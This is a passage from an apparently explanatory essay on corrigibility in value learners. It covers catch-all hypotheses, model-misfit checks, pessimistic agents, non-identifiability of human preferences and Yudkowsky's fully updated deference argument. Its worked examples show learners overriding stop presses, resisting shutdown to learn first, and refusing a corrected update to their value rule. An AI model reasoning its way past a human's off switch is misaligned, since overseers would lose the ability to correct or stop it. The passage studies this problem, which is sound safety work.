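Wenmackers and Romeijn developed a formal version of the catch-all that doesn't require inventing a likelihood. They define it as the set of all probability distributions over the evidence that aren't covered by any explicit hypothesis. In their "vocal" version, the catch-all's prior and likelihood appear in the equations as symbols without values. In their "silent" version, neither appears, and every probability is conditional on the truth being among the explicit hypotheses.

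Their example is a food inspector who tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five test positive. In a careful kitchen, the probability of this is 0.01⁵ (one in ten billion), and in a careless one it is 0.2⁵ (about one in 3,000). If she started with equal priors, "careless" is now over three million times as probable as "careful".

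But both hypotheses made the result very unlikely, so she considers a third, that her test strips are contaminated. She moves some probability from the catch-all to this new hypothesis and keeps the ratio between the two old ones unchanged. Contaminated strips make five positive tests certain, so if all three hypotheses have equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen after the tests.

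How a person objects could matter a lot to a value learner. If she says "stop, this will delete files I still need", she gives the learner a new hypothesis that makes her objection likely, and the learner can move probability to it. If she only presses a button, her objection still fits the explicit hypotheses badly, but the learner has nothing specific to replace them with. Wenmackers and Romeijn leave the decision to introduce a new hypothesis outside their model, so a learner built this way would need another procedure to decide when to look for one.

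Until it finds one, the learner still has to act. Suppose that no plan can lose more than 10. The likelihood most favorable to obedience makes it certain that the plan is bad and that a press occurs. Even then, the learner obeys only if 10d exceeds 0.4 × (1 − d), where d is the probability of the catch-all and 0.4 is what the explicit hypotheses contribute in favor of continuing. If d is below about 3.8%, no likelihood makes the learner obey. Above that, some likelihoods make it stop and others make it continue, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one to another. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their framework determines what an agent should believe only on the supposition that the true theory is among those the agent is considering.

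The framework also has a long-run problem. Ordinary Bayesian learning guarantees that an agent's predictions come to match those of the true hypothesis. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the framework loses this guarantee when the agent adds new hypotheses as they come up. The paper offers a repaired version that keeps a form of the guarantee.

### Checking how well the model predicts people

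A poor fit between a model and people's behavior can be a warning even when nobody knows the right model. The learner in the plan example predicts a press on about 6% of the plans it rates as 99% good. Suppose it proposes 20 such plans and the human stops five of them. If its model were right and the presses were independent, five or more presses would happen only about 0.5% of the time. Designers could program the learner to treat a result this unlikely as a sign that its model is wrong, and to obey from then on.

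An objection is then evidence about the plan, as before, and also adds to a count that can discredit the model. The learner may override the first few presses, but after the fifth, it obeys without working out whether each press was a mistake.

This check depends on the error rate the learner expects. If the learner can revise that rate, the warning disappears, as it did with the coffee orders. Milli and colleagues avoid this problem with a check that doesn't need the right error rate. It works for a robot that acts on its maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the values that make the orders it has received most probable. The procedure is:

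1. For a fixed number of rounds, the robot obeys every order.
2. For each of these orders, it works out which values would best explain that order alone, and whether it would have chosen the same action if it had those values.
3. If it would have chosen the same action nearly every time, it starts acting on its own estimate, based on all the orders so far.
4. If not, it concludes that its list of features is probably incomplete, and keeps obeying.

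Milli and colleagues prove that, if the values it considers are not too extreme, such a robot follows any first order that is the best action under some values on its list. A single order from a careless human usually passes because some values on the list make it look sensible. An order fails if none of them make it the best choice.

Suppose a robot knows about two features and can choose between three actions, which have values of −1, 0 and +1 on both features. If the human likes the features overall, she should order the third action, and if she dislikes them, the first. She should never strictly prefer the middle one. If she orders it, she has either made a mistake or cares about something else. An occasional mistake lowers the robot's score only slightly, but a low score over many rounds suggests that a feature is missing.

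Milli and colleagues also prove that the maximum-likelihood robot acts the same whatever value it assumes for the rationality parameter β (in their paper, a higher β means a less reliable human). A robot following the optimal Bayesian policy lacks this protection, and they don't know of a similarly simple check for it. Designers may therefore do better with a cruder learner whose failures they can detect. In simulations, the check improved the maximum-likelihood robot's results when features were missing and did not worsen them otherwise.

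The check would also catch the sign error in Carey's first shutdown game if the game were repeated. The faulty learner could never explain an order to take the safe action, so a few such orders during the trial period would keep it obedient. But the check can miss other errors, as Carey warned. If a missing feature matters only in situations that don't come up during the trial period, the robot passes and starts overriding people, and Milli and colleagues' rule does not run the check again.

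Bobu and colleagues propose a gradual check, which they tried on a robot arm. The robot estimates β together with the human's objective, and in their paper, a higher β means that her input fits the objective better. If β is low for every objective on its list, the robot concludes that it doesn't understand her. The update is ordinary Bayesian inference over values and reliability, as in a wider prior, but designers interpret a low β differently. They take it as a sign that the robot's list is inadequate, rather than that the human is unreliable, as in the off-switch game, where a low β gives the learner less reason to defer. The calculation doesn't favor either interpretation, so designers have to choose one and decide what the robot does next.

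Bobu and colleagues also concede that a robot can mistake a gap in its list for slight noise in the human's input. This becomes more likely as the list grows, because a longer list is more likely to contain something that fits any single input. A wide prior can therefore make the check less sensitive, so the robot needs more human input to detect the gap.

Any such check takes some things as fixed, including which predictions to test, how bad a fit counts as failure, and what to do after a failure. Obedience seems a reasonable fallback when the human is competent, but the toddler in the autonomous car could also produce five presses in 20, and the learner would obey those too.

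### Planning for the worst plausible model

The other designs change what the learner believes or when it stops relying on its beliefs. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, change how it chooses. Their agent keeps probabilities over many world-models, which predict what it will observe and how much reward it will get. It also keeps probabilities over models of a mentor, who may be a human and can choose actions on the agent's behalf. At each step, the agent does the following:

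1. It updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule.
2. It ranks the world-models by probability and takes them from the top until together they cover more than a set share of the total, such as 95%. Cohen and Hutter call this share β, but it measures pessimism and has nothing to do with the rationality parameter.
3. For each policy it could follow, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and it picks the policy for which this worst case is best.
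4. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do. If this beats its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero, it lets the mentor choose the action.

A simplified version of this rule gives a different result for the plan. The learner starts 99% sure that the plan is good, so "good" alone covers more than 95% of the probability and the learner acts. If the human presses stop, the probability that the plan is good falls to 84%. The learner must then include "bad" to reach 95%, which makes the worst case of continuing −10. Stopping is worth 0, so the learner stops. A learner that maximizes expected value would continue on the same evidence.

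Pessimism makes a single press harder to override, but not impossible. A learner that maximizes expected value overrides a press if it was more than 95% sure beforehand. The 95% pessimistic learner overrides it only if it was more than about 99.7% sure.

Cohen and Hutter's own setting has no stop button. When the agent asks, the mentor acts and the agent cannot override the action. An unrequested objection is just another observation, and it matters only if it changes which models are in the set or what they predict. On the other hand, the mentor doesn't have to recognize danger in the agent's plans. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human monitor may fail to see that a series of actions leads to disaster, even if she would never take those actions herself.

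They prove three main results. In the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The probability that it asks the mentor tends to zero. And if an event from a broad class has not yet happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, even if nobody has told it what the event is.

The proof of the third result gives an example of doubt that evidence doesn't remove. It uses a copy of the true world-model that makes the same predictions until a particular event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence from before the event can change the two models' relative probability, because their predictions are identical until then. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the copy in its set of models, causing the event has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses something else or, if every option has a worst case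 of zero, lets the mentor decide.

The level of pessimism needed may be very high. Cohen and Hutter show that the probability of the agent breaking such a precedent is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true model, and c is how probable the copy is relative to it. If w is 0.5 and c is one in a thousand, keeping this bound at 1% requires a pessimism of 99.9995%. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising w by letting the mentor act for a while first. They also note an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good, although that experiment used a different kind of agent. The guarantee covers only the first occurrence of an event, so it does not protect against a harm the mentor has already caused.

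The agent's deference to the mentor is temporary by design, since the agent eventually almost stops asking. This is less worrying if the assumptions hold, because by then the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and the protection against new events doesn't depend on further questions. But the agent receives its reward as a number and has no way to doubt that this number reflects what people want, so whoever designs the reward has to get it right.

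The results also assume that the true environment is among the agent's world-models and that the mentor's actual policy is among its mentor-models. Cohen and Hutter require only that each collection be countable, meaning that its members could be numbered one by one. One such collection contains every world-model that a computer program can approximate, and they argue that this is large enough to make the assumption about the environment innocuous. That seems fair in theory, but nobody can do the calculations for such a collection. They say that their agent is tractable only when its collection of models is very simple, and they hope that approximations will keep its good properties.

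A simple model class may not contain the true model, and pessimism then protects the agent only against the models it still considers plausible. After twenty days, the assistant in the coffee example gave odds of about 130,000 to 1 that the woman prefers coffee. Even with pessimism set to 99.999%, it would plan only for that hypothesis.

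## Theory: why behaviour alone cannot show which model of people is right

A learner that starts with several models of how people behave cannot find out which one is right just by watching people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this holds even for a learner that can already predict everything a person will do.

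The theory divides a person into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function is what she wants. The planner turns what she wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes, so it serves as the human model. Together they produce a policy, which gives her action in every situation. The learner knows the policy and has to infer the reward function and the planner from it.

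### One choice, three explanations

Suppose a woman can allow a plan or stop it, and the learner knows that she will stop it. At least three explanations fit:

| How she chooses | Value of stopping | Value of allowing | What the learner should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| She picks the best option | 1 | 0 | Stop |
| She picks the worst option | −1 | 0 | Carry on |
| She stops the plan whatever she wants | 0 | 0 | Either |

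The same trick works for everything she ever does. If we give a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, she is perfectly rational. If we negate that reward and assume a planner that minimizes reward, her behaviour is the same but she gets everything wrong. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces her actual behaviour fits any reward, including one under which stopping this plan is a catastrophe. This planner is enough to prove Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

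If the three explanations in the table are equally likely, stopping is worth (1 − 1 + 0) / 3 = 0 on average, the same as allowing. Her decision then gives the learner no reason to prefer either. Minimising the worst-case loss doesn't help much. If rewards can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the wrong choice can lose up to 2. A learner that tosses a coin can still lose 1 on average, and no other strategy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general result that whatever the learner does, some reward function makes it lose at least half of the largest possible loss.

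Researchers already knew of a milder ambiguity in inferring rewards from behaviour, which remains even when the human model is right. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour then determines the reward only up to a term that depends on the state. This term moves reward between earlier and later steps without changing which policy is best. Watching the same person in several environments can deal with the practical consequences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that, if the environments differ in the right way, the learned reward will work in new ones even though the learner has not fully identified the person's true reward.

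Observing her in more environments doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because all three explanations match her policy in every environment. Her beliefs are also unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much an agent's behaviour leaves undetermined about its model of how its world works.

### Why simpler explanations do not win

The explanations in the table look contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and argue as follows:

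1. Any planner and reward that fit her behaviour will produce her policy when run together. So no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
2. Each contrived pair consists of that program plus a few lines, such as "ignore the reward and do this".
3. The contrived pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.

The true pair also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes, and how bad they are. Suppose this makes it only 20 bits longer than the contrived pairs. Under a prior that halves with every extra bit, the true pair starts out about a million times less probable than a contrived one. Data on her behaviour can't change that ratio, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

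The true pair is at best as simple as the contrived ones. Even if her behaviour comes from her wants and biases, and the shortest program for it contains them, a contrived pair can use that program unchanged. The program also need not indicate which part is her wants.

The claim that the true pair needs extra information is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for it partly on the grounds that a full account of human bias would need a lot of detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of someone's social security number affect how much she will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people disagree about what counts as a mistake, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour. The last point is fairly weak evidence, since a simple way may exist but be hard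 to find.

However, one of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the true pair gives a new pair that fits the same behaviour and is only slightly longer. So even if the true pair were the simplest, a preference for simplicity would barely favour it over the reversed pair.

These results depend on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true pair is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claims to languages that can express basic operations briefly. They also consider other measures of simplicity. Penalising slow programs doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules out the three contrived pairs, but probably lets in others that divide the complexity differently.

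### Which errors in the human model matter

Designers rarely leave the planner unspecified, and usually assume that people are noisily rational. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows, for a learner with unlimited data, how wrong this assumption can be before the learned reward is wrong too.

A wrong value for the rationality parameter β (higher means a more reliable person) is harmless if the learner can rescale its estimates of value to compensate. The noisily rational formula contains only the product of β and the difference in value, so a learner that assumes twice the true β will infer differences half as large and still rank everything correctly. This is consistent with the earlier finding that overestimating β does particular harm, because a learner with little data or a fixed scale of values can't correct for the mistake by rescaling.

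Other errors are harmless only for some purposes. Suppose a woman prefers A to B and B to C, but chooses them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. A learner that assumes noisy rationality will correctly infer that A is best but wrongly rank C above B. If A runs out, it gives her C. Skalse and Abate prove that the noisily rational model finds the right optimal policies as long as the best action is always the most likely and every action has some chance of being chosen. It gets the full ranking of policies right only if nothing but β is wrong. Even the guarantee about optimal policies fails in the Linda problem, where most people choose the worse answer. A learner that assumes people never make mistakes has neither guarantee if its model is wrong in any way.

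The learner gets no warning when its behavioural model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the reward recovered under a wrong model is still well defined, but is not necessarily the agent's own.

Small errors can also matter a lot. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distance between reward functions that is 0 when they rank all policies the same way, 1 when they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 when they are roughly unrelated. The discount rate is how much a person values the next step relative to the present one. If the learner's discount rate is wrong by any amount, it can't guarantee that the reward it learns will be at a distance of less than 0.5 from the right one. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a learner with nearly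 the right discount rate would learn nearly the right reward.

Their explanation uses a route with an optional detour, and numbers make it easier to follow. Going straight is worth 0. The detour pays an amount a now and b one step later. The woman values the next step at 0.98 of the present, the learner assumes 0.99, and her choices show that the detour is worth 1 to her. The learner needs values for which

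a + 0.99 × b = 1

It could infer a = 1 and b = 0, which is harmless. But a = −197 and b = 200 fit equally well. At the correct rate of 0.98, the second pair makes the detour worth −197 + 196 = −1, so anyone who plans with the learned reward and the right discount rate will avoid a detour she wants.

Errors about what she thinks her actions do are just as serious. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where a step to the right goes straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives +1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for going straight right and +2 for each diagonal. Both average +1, so they lead to the same behaviour. On a floor that isn't slippery, however, the first rewards a step to the right and the second penalises it. A learner that is wrong about whether she thinks the floor is slippery can therefore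 learn the opposite of what she wants.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, describes a related problem in which a learner that leaves out relevant circumstances mistakes beliefs and constraints for rewards. For example, if someone takes the bus because she thinks the road is closed, the learner may conclude that she likes buses.

Skalse and Abate's most general result is that no human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward is robust to small errors in the observed policy. The noisily rational model is one of these. With β = 1, a person who values A over B by 0.01 picks A 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time, so a slight bias can make the learner confuse the two. The result holds even when every reward function is large overall, because the part of it that distinguishes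 between policies can be tiny. The problem is therefore not limited to small stakes, where it would matter little.

These results all concern the worst case. A model counts as not robust if it leads the learner to badly misread even one reward function, and a learner could well have a prior against someone paying 197 to get 200 back. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some failures, provided the true reward stays on the list. Their longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong human models caused large errors that shrank as the models improved. The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that a typical learner with a decent human model will go badly wrong.

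### What behaviour does not contain

Because behaviour alone can't show which model of people is right, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people want, or what counts as reasoning well, that nobody can derive from observation alone. People must already share some of them, because they often agree about each other's mistakes.

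One possible source of further evidence is the process that produces the behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob bets as if his is even better, and she calls. If she wants money, she may have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob, she may have judged from his confidence that he will win, and called to let him. These calculations differ even though they lead to the same action, so someone who could inspect Alice's calculation, and knew what each part of it stood for, could tell which one she had made. Nobody can yet read a human brain this way, and deciding what its parts mean may require further assumptions.

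When people are asked about their own mistakes, their answers are also behaviour. A planner that ignores the reward fits the statement "I pressed the wrong button" as well as any other planner does. The statement helps only once the designers have decided how to interpret statements, and the learner has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. This assumption seems modest, and it would rule out the idea that people always want the opposite of what they choose. It helps less where people misjudge themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes what people say about their values, and that some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

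A third option is to learn people's biases from tasks whose goals are known. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) motivates this with a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. A learner that instead assumes a bias towards short-term pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again.

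Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan in small mazes, then used it to infer what those people wanted. There were twelve kinds of simulated person, including short-sighted, overconfident and noisy ones. The score is the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goals:

| What the learner was given or assumed | Average score |
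|---|---|
| The true goals in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| No goals, but people plan almost optimally | 86.4% |
| People are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| People plan optimally | 67.0% |
| No goals, and no assumption that people plan well | 2.6% |

The last learner scored almost nothing but predicted behaviour well. When the simulated person planned optimally, it predicted 72.4% of her actions in new mazes, compared with 62.0% for the learner that had seen true goals. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect this, since it implies that predicting people well is not evidence of understanding what they want.

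Shah and colleagues are cautious about their method because its neural network plans only approximately. For people who plan optimally, an exact planner scored 98.1%, while the network trained on known goals scored 86.9%. They conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their results look more mixed than that, since the exact planner did well only when its assumption about how people plan was roughly right. It scored only 8.7% on people who were noisily rational, and 71.9% on average.

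Someone has to supply the known goals, because behaviour alone does not reveal them. The learner must also assume that people have the same biases in tasks where their goals are unknown as in tasks where their goals are known. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may use different shortcuts in different areas. A designer might know what someone wants in a maze or a quiz and still not know how that person errs when deciding whether to stop an AI system. The study also had no human participants.

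A bias that designers know about can even help a learner infer what a person values. *Human irrationality* gives the example of someone choosing a path near a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her choice reveals nothing about that preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more.

Researchers have recently looked for weaker assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's policy stays fixed. It infers the preferences of someone who is still learning, without assuming that she is noisily optimal, but it still needs some assumption about how her learning relates to what she wants.

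### Doubt that data cannot remove

The contrived explanations fit a person's behaviour exactly as well as the true one, so a learner that gives them some weight will never lose its doubt by watching people. This seems promising for second-order uncertainty, since the doubts in earlier examples faded as evidence came in.

Take the learner that is 99% sure its plan is good, based on a woman's past choices, and thinks she errs 5% of the time. Now give it a 10% chance that the reversed explanation is true, so that she wants the opposite of what her choices suggest and also uses the stop button the wrong way round. Under that explanation, the plan has only a 1% chance of being good. The overall probability is

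0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892

More data of the same kind can never raise this above 90%. With a 10.8% chance that the plan is bad and a human who errs 5% of the time, the learner ought to defer. But under the reversed explanation, she gets the button wrong 95% of the time. The two options are worth

acting: 0.9 × 9.8 − 0.1 × 9.8 = 7.84

deferring: 0.9 × 9.4 − 0.1 × 9.4 = 7.52

The doubt has reduced both values by a fifth, so the learner still acts. If she manages to press stop anyway, the probability that the plan is good falls from 89% to 77%, and continuing is still worth about 5.4. Without the doubt, the probability would have fallen further, from 99% to 84%. The press doesn't change the 10%, because both explanations gave the press the same probability. If the learner thought the two explanations equally likely, it would learn nothing about the plan from her decision.

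A different 10% doubt works much better. Suppose the learner doubts whether her past choices reflect what she wants, since she may be like someone who keeps buying cigarettes while wanting to quit, but assumes she uses the stop button properly. The plan again has an 89.2% chance of being good. Deferring is now worth 8.42 and acting 7.84, so the learner waits. If she presses stop, that chance falls to about 30%, and the learner stops.

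But this doubt affects what the learner expects her to do with the button, so evidence can remove it. If she allows one plan of this kind, the 10% falls to about 0.7%, and the learner carries out the next such plan without asking, even if she allowed the first by mistake.

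## Argument: whether the problem returns one level up

A learner can defer to a woman because it doubts whether her past choices show what she wants, then lose most of that doubt once she approves a single plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that any deference based on uncertainty will end in a similar way, and that making the learner uncertain about more things only moves the problem up a level. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, disagrees, and *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) contains an exchange between them.

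### Learning first and optimising afterwards

Yudkowsky starts with a learner whose goal is a meta-utility function, a rule for working out the right utility function from facts about the world. Arbital's *Moral uncertainty* gives the example of an agent for which eating cake is worth €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and €10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. This agent has a reason to study history. A value learner's rule refers to people instead, so the learner uses its inference procedure to find out what to aim for, and the same procedure defines what counts as the right answer.

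His argument then has seven steps:

1. The learner doesn't know which utility function is right, but it expects people to act on the right one.
2. If people try to stop it, its best guess is probably wrong, and leaving matters to them is better than carrying on with a guess.
3. The learner also has the option of avoiding shutdown, learning what it was missing, and then optimising.
4. If it is much more capable than people are, it will rate this option above leaving matters to them.
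5. It can see this in advance, so it has a reason to resist being stopped now.
6. Any doubt that remains after it has learned all it can makes no difference, because it averages over the remaining candidates.
7. No rule that designers currently know how to write would lead it to the right values, so they will need to be able to stop it.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates the first few steps with a learner that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, and considers all three equally likely. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer tries to switch it off, which rules out blue. Red paperclips and yellow staples now each have an even chance of being right. Making a mixture of the two guarantees half the possible value.

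Suppose that people on their own would achieve 70% of what the learner could achieve if it knew the answer. Letting them switch it off is then worth 70%, while guessing is worth 50%, so the learner complies. With more candidates, guessing is worth less and the learner has more reason to comply. But it could also refuse, find out which product people want, and make that. If finding out uses up 5% of the value, this option is worth 95%, and the learner would prefer it unless people could achieve more than that on their own.

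The original off-switch game leaves this option out because the human's decision is the only source of information. Adding it changes the first example in the same way. The plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and the human errs 5% of the time, so acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 5.5. If the learner could bypass the human and study people until it knew whether the plan was good, it would get 0.6 × 10 = 6, minus any value lost by doing the study. If that loss is below 0.5, the learner won't defer, because it expects to use people's knowledge better than they would.

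A Bayesian learner can foresee that it will have no use for the switch, even though it can't predict which way its beliefs will move or what it will decide. In this example, it expects to find out that the plan is good with probability 0.6 and that it is bad with probability 0.4, so on average it expects its belief to stay at 0.6. In both cases, it will make the decision without her. Yudkowsky adds that if programmers can foresee this about a very capable system, the system can foresee it too. He thinks roughly human-level reasoning, or perhaps even less, would also be enough.

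This part of the argument looks sound for a learner that can evade the off switch and gather information easily. It applies less to a system that learns mostly by asking people and can't get out of their reach, because that system would gain little by refusing to stop.

### Doubt that nothing can resolve

A learner can stop deferring even if it never becomes certain. In Arbital's example, someone flips a fair quantum coin inside a sealed box, and explosives then destroy the box. An agent's right utility function is U1 if the coin came up heads and U2 if it came up tails, but the agent can never find out which. It will behave exactly like an agent with the single fixed utility function 0.5 × U1 + 0.5 × U2.

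Suppose that it has three plans to choose from:

| Plan | Value if heads | Value if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Because of its doubt, the agent chooses C, a compromise that may be safer than A or B. But people can't change its choice by telling it what they want, because that is no evidence about the coin. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem about averaging reward functions gives the same result. It also explains why the learner with a permanent 10% doubt about whether people always want the opposite of what they choose still acted without asking.

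### Why informative objections run out

Designers could try to make the doubt last by having the learner believe that watching people will never tell it which candidate is right. Yudkowsky replies that this belief would also remove its reason to defer. The office-supplies learner complied because it thought that people's actions depend on which product is right, and if they do, it can find out which one is right by watching. If they don't, deferring to people is no better than guessing.

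In a possible middle case, people act in ways that are fairly good under every remaining candidate, so their behaviour is still valuable even though it doesn't help the learner tell the candidates apart. Yudkowsky thinks a more capable learner could probably find something even better under all the candidates, as the agent with the sealed box did with plan C.

In the plan example, the human's first answer is worth waiting for because it is informative, but for the same reason it ends the learner's deference. The learner is 60% sure that the plan is good and asks the human, who errs 5% of the time. If she approves, the probability rises to 96.6%, above the 95% at which the learner stops deferring. If she then has second thoughts and presses stop, and the learner treats her two answers as independent, they cancel out and the probability returns to 60%. Carrying on is still worth 2, so the learner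 carries on.

The dilemma is less strict if the learner never runs out of things to learn from people. People may keep learning things that the learner can't observe, or each new plan may raise a question that their earlier behaviour didn't answer. The learner could then keep deferring for as long as they know something it doesn't. But designers want an off switch mainly for cases where the learner is wrong about what it thinks it already knows, and new information like this doesn't help much in those cases.

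### The same problem for the learning rule

Yudkowsky argues that if the programmers notice the learner's rule is wrong and want to replace it, the learner will resist for the same reason an agent with a fixed goal resists having its goal changed.

In the coffee example, the assistant is 99.7% sure after ten days that the woman prefers coffee, although what she wants depends on how she slept. Her programmer offers an update that takes her sleep into account and would serve coffee on six days out of ten and tea on four. Using its current model, the assistant expects to be right on 9.97 days out of ten if it serves coffee every day, and on about six if it accepts the update. An assistant that only cares about giving her the right drink would therefore refuse the update, even though the current version is actually right on six days out of ten and the updated one on all ten.

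More intelligence doesn't fix this. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* points out that an alien species would arrive at the same rules of Bayesian updating as we do but write a different rule for turning facts about the world into values. A learner can therefore use its own standards to discover a mistake about the facts, but if its rule for picking out values is wrong, it has no other standard to check that rule against.

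Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studies a related problem. An agent that is learning values already has some, and these can affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the process. He finds that this problem can be fully solved for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions. Such a learner would have no incentive to push people towards answers that are easy to satisfy, but the solution doesn't help if its designers gave it the wrong learning process.

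Much therefore depends on whether anyone can write the right rule. Yudkowsky (2017) says in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved* that nobody knows a simple meta-utility function that would turn observations of humans into their true values, or even into a good target for an AI with a limited task. He accepts that a simple one could exist in principle, even though human values are complicated.

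### Death in Damascus

Yudkowsky also considers what a learner would have to believe to agree with its programmers that they should shut it down. It would have to believe that its conclusions about values will be wrong even after it accounts for people trying to stop it, and that the programmers will do better without it. Ordinary updating doesn't produce these beliefs. If the learner sees people moving towards the shutdown button, it revises its beliefs and then thinks it should act on the revised beliefs.

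He therefore suggests looking for some kind of recursive belief in one's own flawedness, and compares it to a puzzle in decision theory called Death in Damascus. You must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death will be waiting in one of them. Death is an excellent predictor and has told you that whichever city you choose will be the wrong one. If you decide to stay, that is evidence that Death is in Damascus and you should flee, but deciding to flee is evidence that Death is in Aleppo and you should stay.

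A learner in this position could stop, an option the traveller lacks. Suppose it believes that whichever plan it ends up favouring has a 70% chance of being worth −10 and a 30% chance of being worth +10. Its favourite plan then has an expected value of −4. Switching to another plan doesn't help, because that plan becomes the new favourite and the same odds apply to it. Stopping is worth 0, so the learner stops.

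Yudkowsky offers this only as a direction for research. Some nonstandard decision theories can represent the puzzle, but he says it isn't clear that any of them produces reasoning that designers could use. A more basic difficulty is that the learner's belief that it is flawed also has to hold up against the evidence. If its favourite plans keep turning out well, that is strong evidence against a 70% failure rate.

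### How routine evidence removes the doubt

The catch-all hypothesis is the simplest form of such a belief. In the example where the explicit hypotheses make the plan 99% likely to be good, the learner obeys a press only if the catch-all's probability is above about 8.2%. Suppose that probability starts at 10%.

Most of what the learner sees is routine, such as a woman ordering what it expected her to order. Let each routine observation have probability 0.9 under the main model, made up of the explicit hypotheses, and 0.5 under the catch-all. After one of them, the probability of the catch-all is

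0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.058

This is already too low. If the learner's estimate for the plan itself stays the same, further observations have the following effect:

| Routine observations | Catch-all | Chance the plan is good after a press | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 46% | Stops |
| 1 | 5.8% | 57% | Carries on |
| 5 | 0.6% | 80% | Carries on |
| 10 | 0.03% | 84% | Carries on |

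After ten observations, the learner responds to a press almost exactly as it would without a catch-all.

The doubt should fade if the main model is right, but a wrong model can also predict routine behaviour well. A surprising observation has probability 0.1 under the main model and 0.5 under the catch-all, so it multiplies the odds of the catch-all by 5 and cancels out nearly three routine ones. In the long run, the catch-all gains only if more than about 27% of observations are surprising. If the main model gets everyday choices mostly right but is badly wrong about one rare, important kind of plan, the doubt will therefore fade before such a plan comes up.

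Early tests would miss this, because they would examine the learner while it still had its initial doubt. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares this kind of problem to designing a cargo ship that engineers can only test on a lake. They can fix every leak they find there, but they also have to predict the effects of years of wear and an ocean storm. According to the post, the most important thing to guarantee in advance for an AI system is that its "understanding that it may be flawed" doesn't go away as it learns.

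A commenter on the post objects that Bayesian learners can always be corrected. If the sun stopped rising in the east, people would change their minds after a few mornings, however many sunrises they had seen. The commenter also thinks that a good reasoner should start looking for new hypotheses after seeing something that had a one-in-a-billion chance under its current ones.

The calculation partly supports this. After ten routine observations, four surprises in a row bring the catch-all back above 8.2%. After 100 routine observations, it takes 37 surprises, but by the commenter's standard, nine would be enough to make the learner look for a new hypothesis. The learner therefore never loses its doubt permanently. However, a press of the off switch on a good plan has a 5% chance under the learner's model, so it would take about seven independent presses to reach one in a billion, and an off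 switch should work on the first press.

### A floor under the doubt

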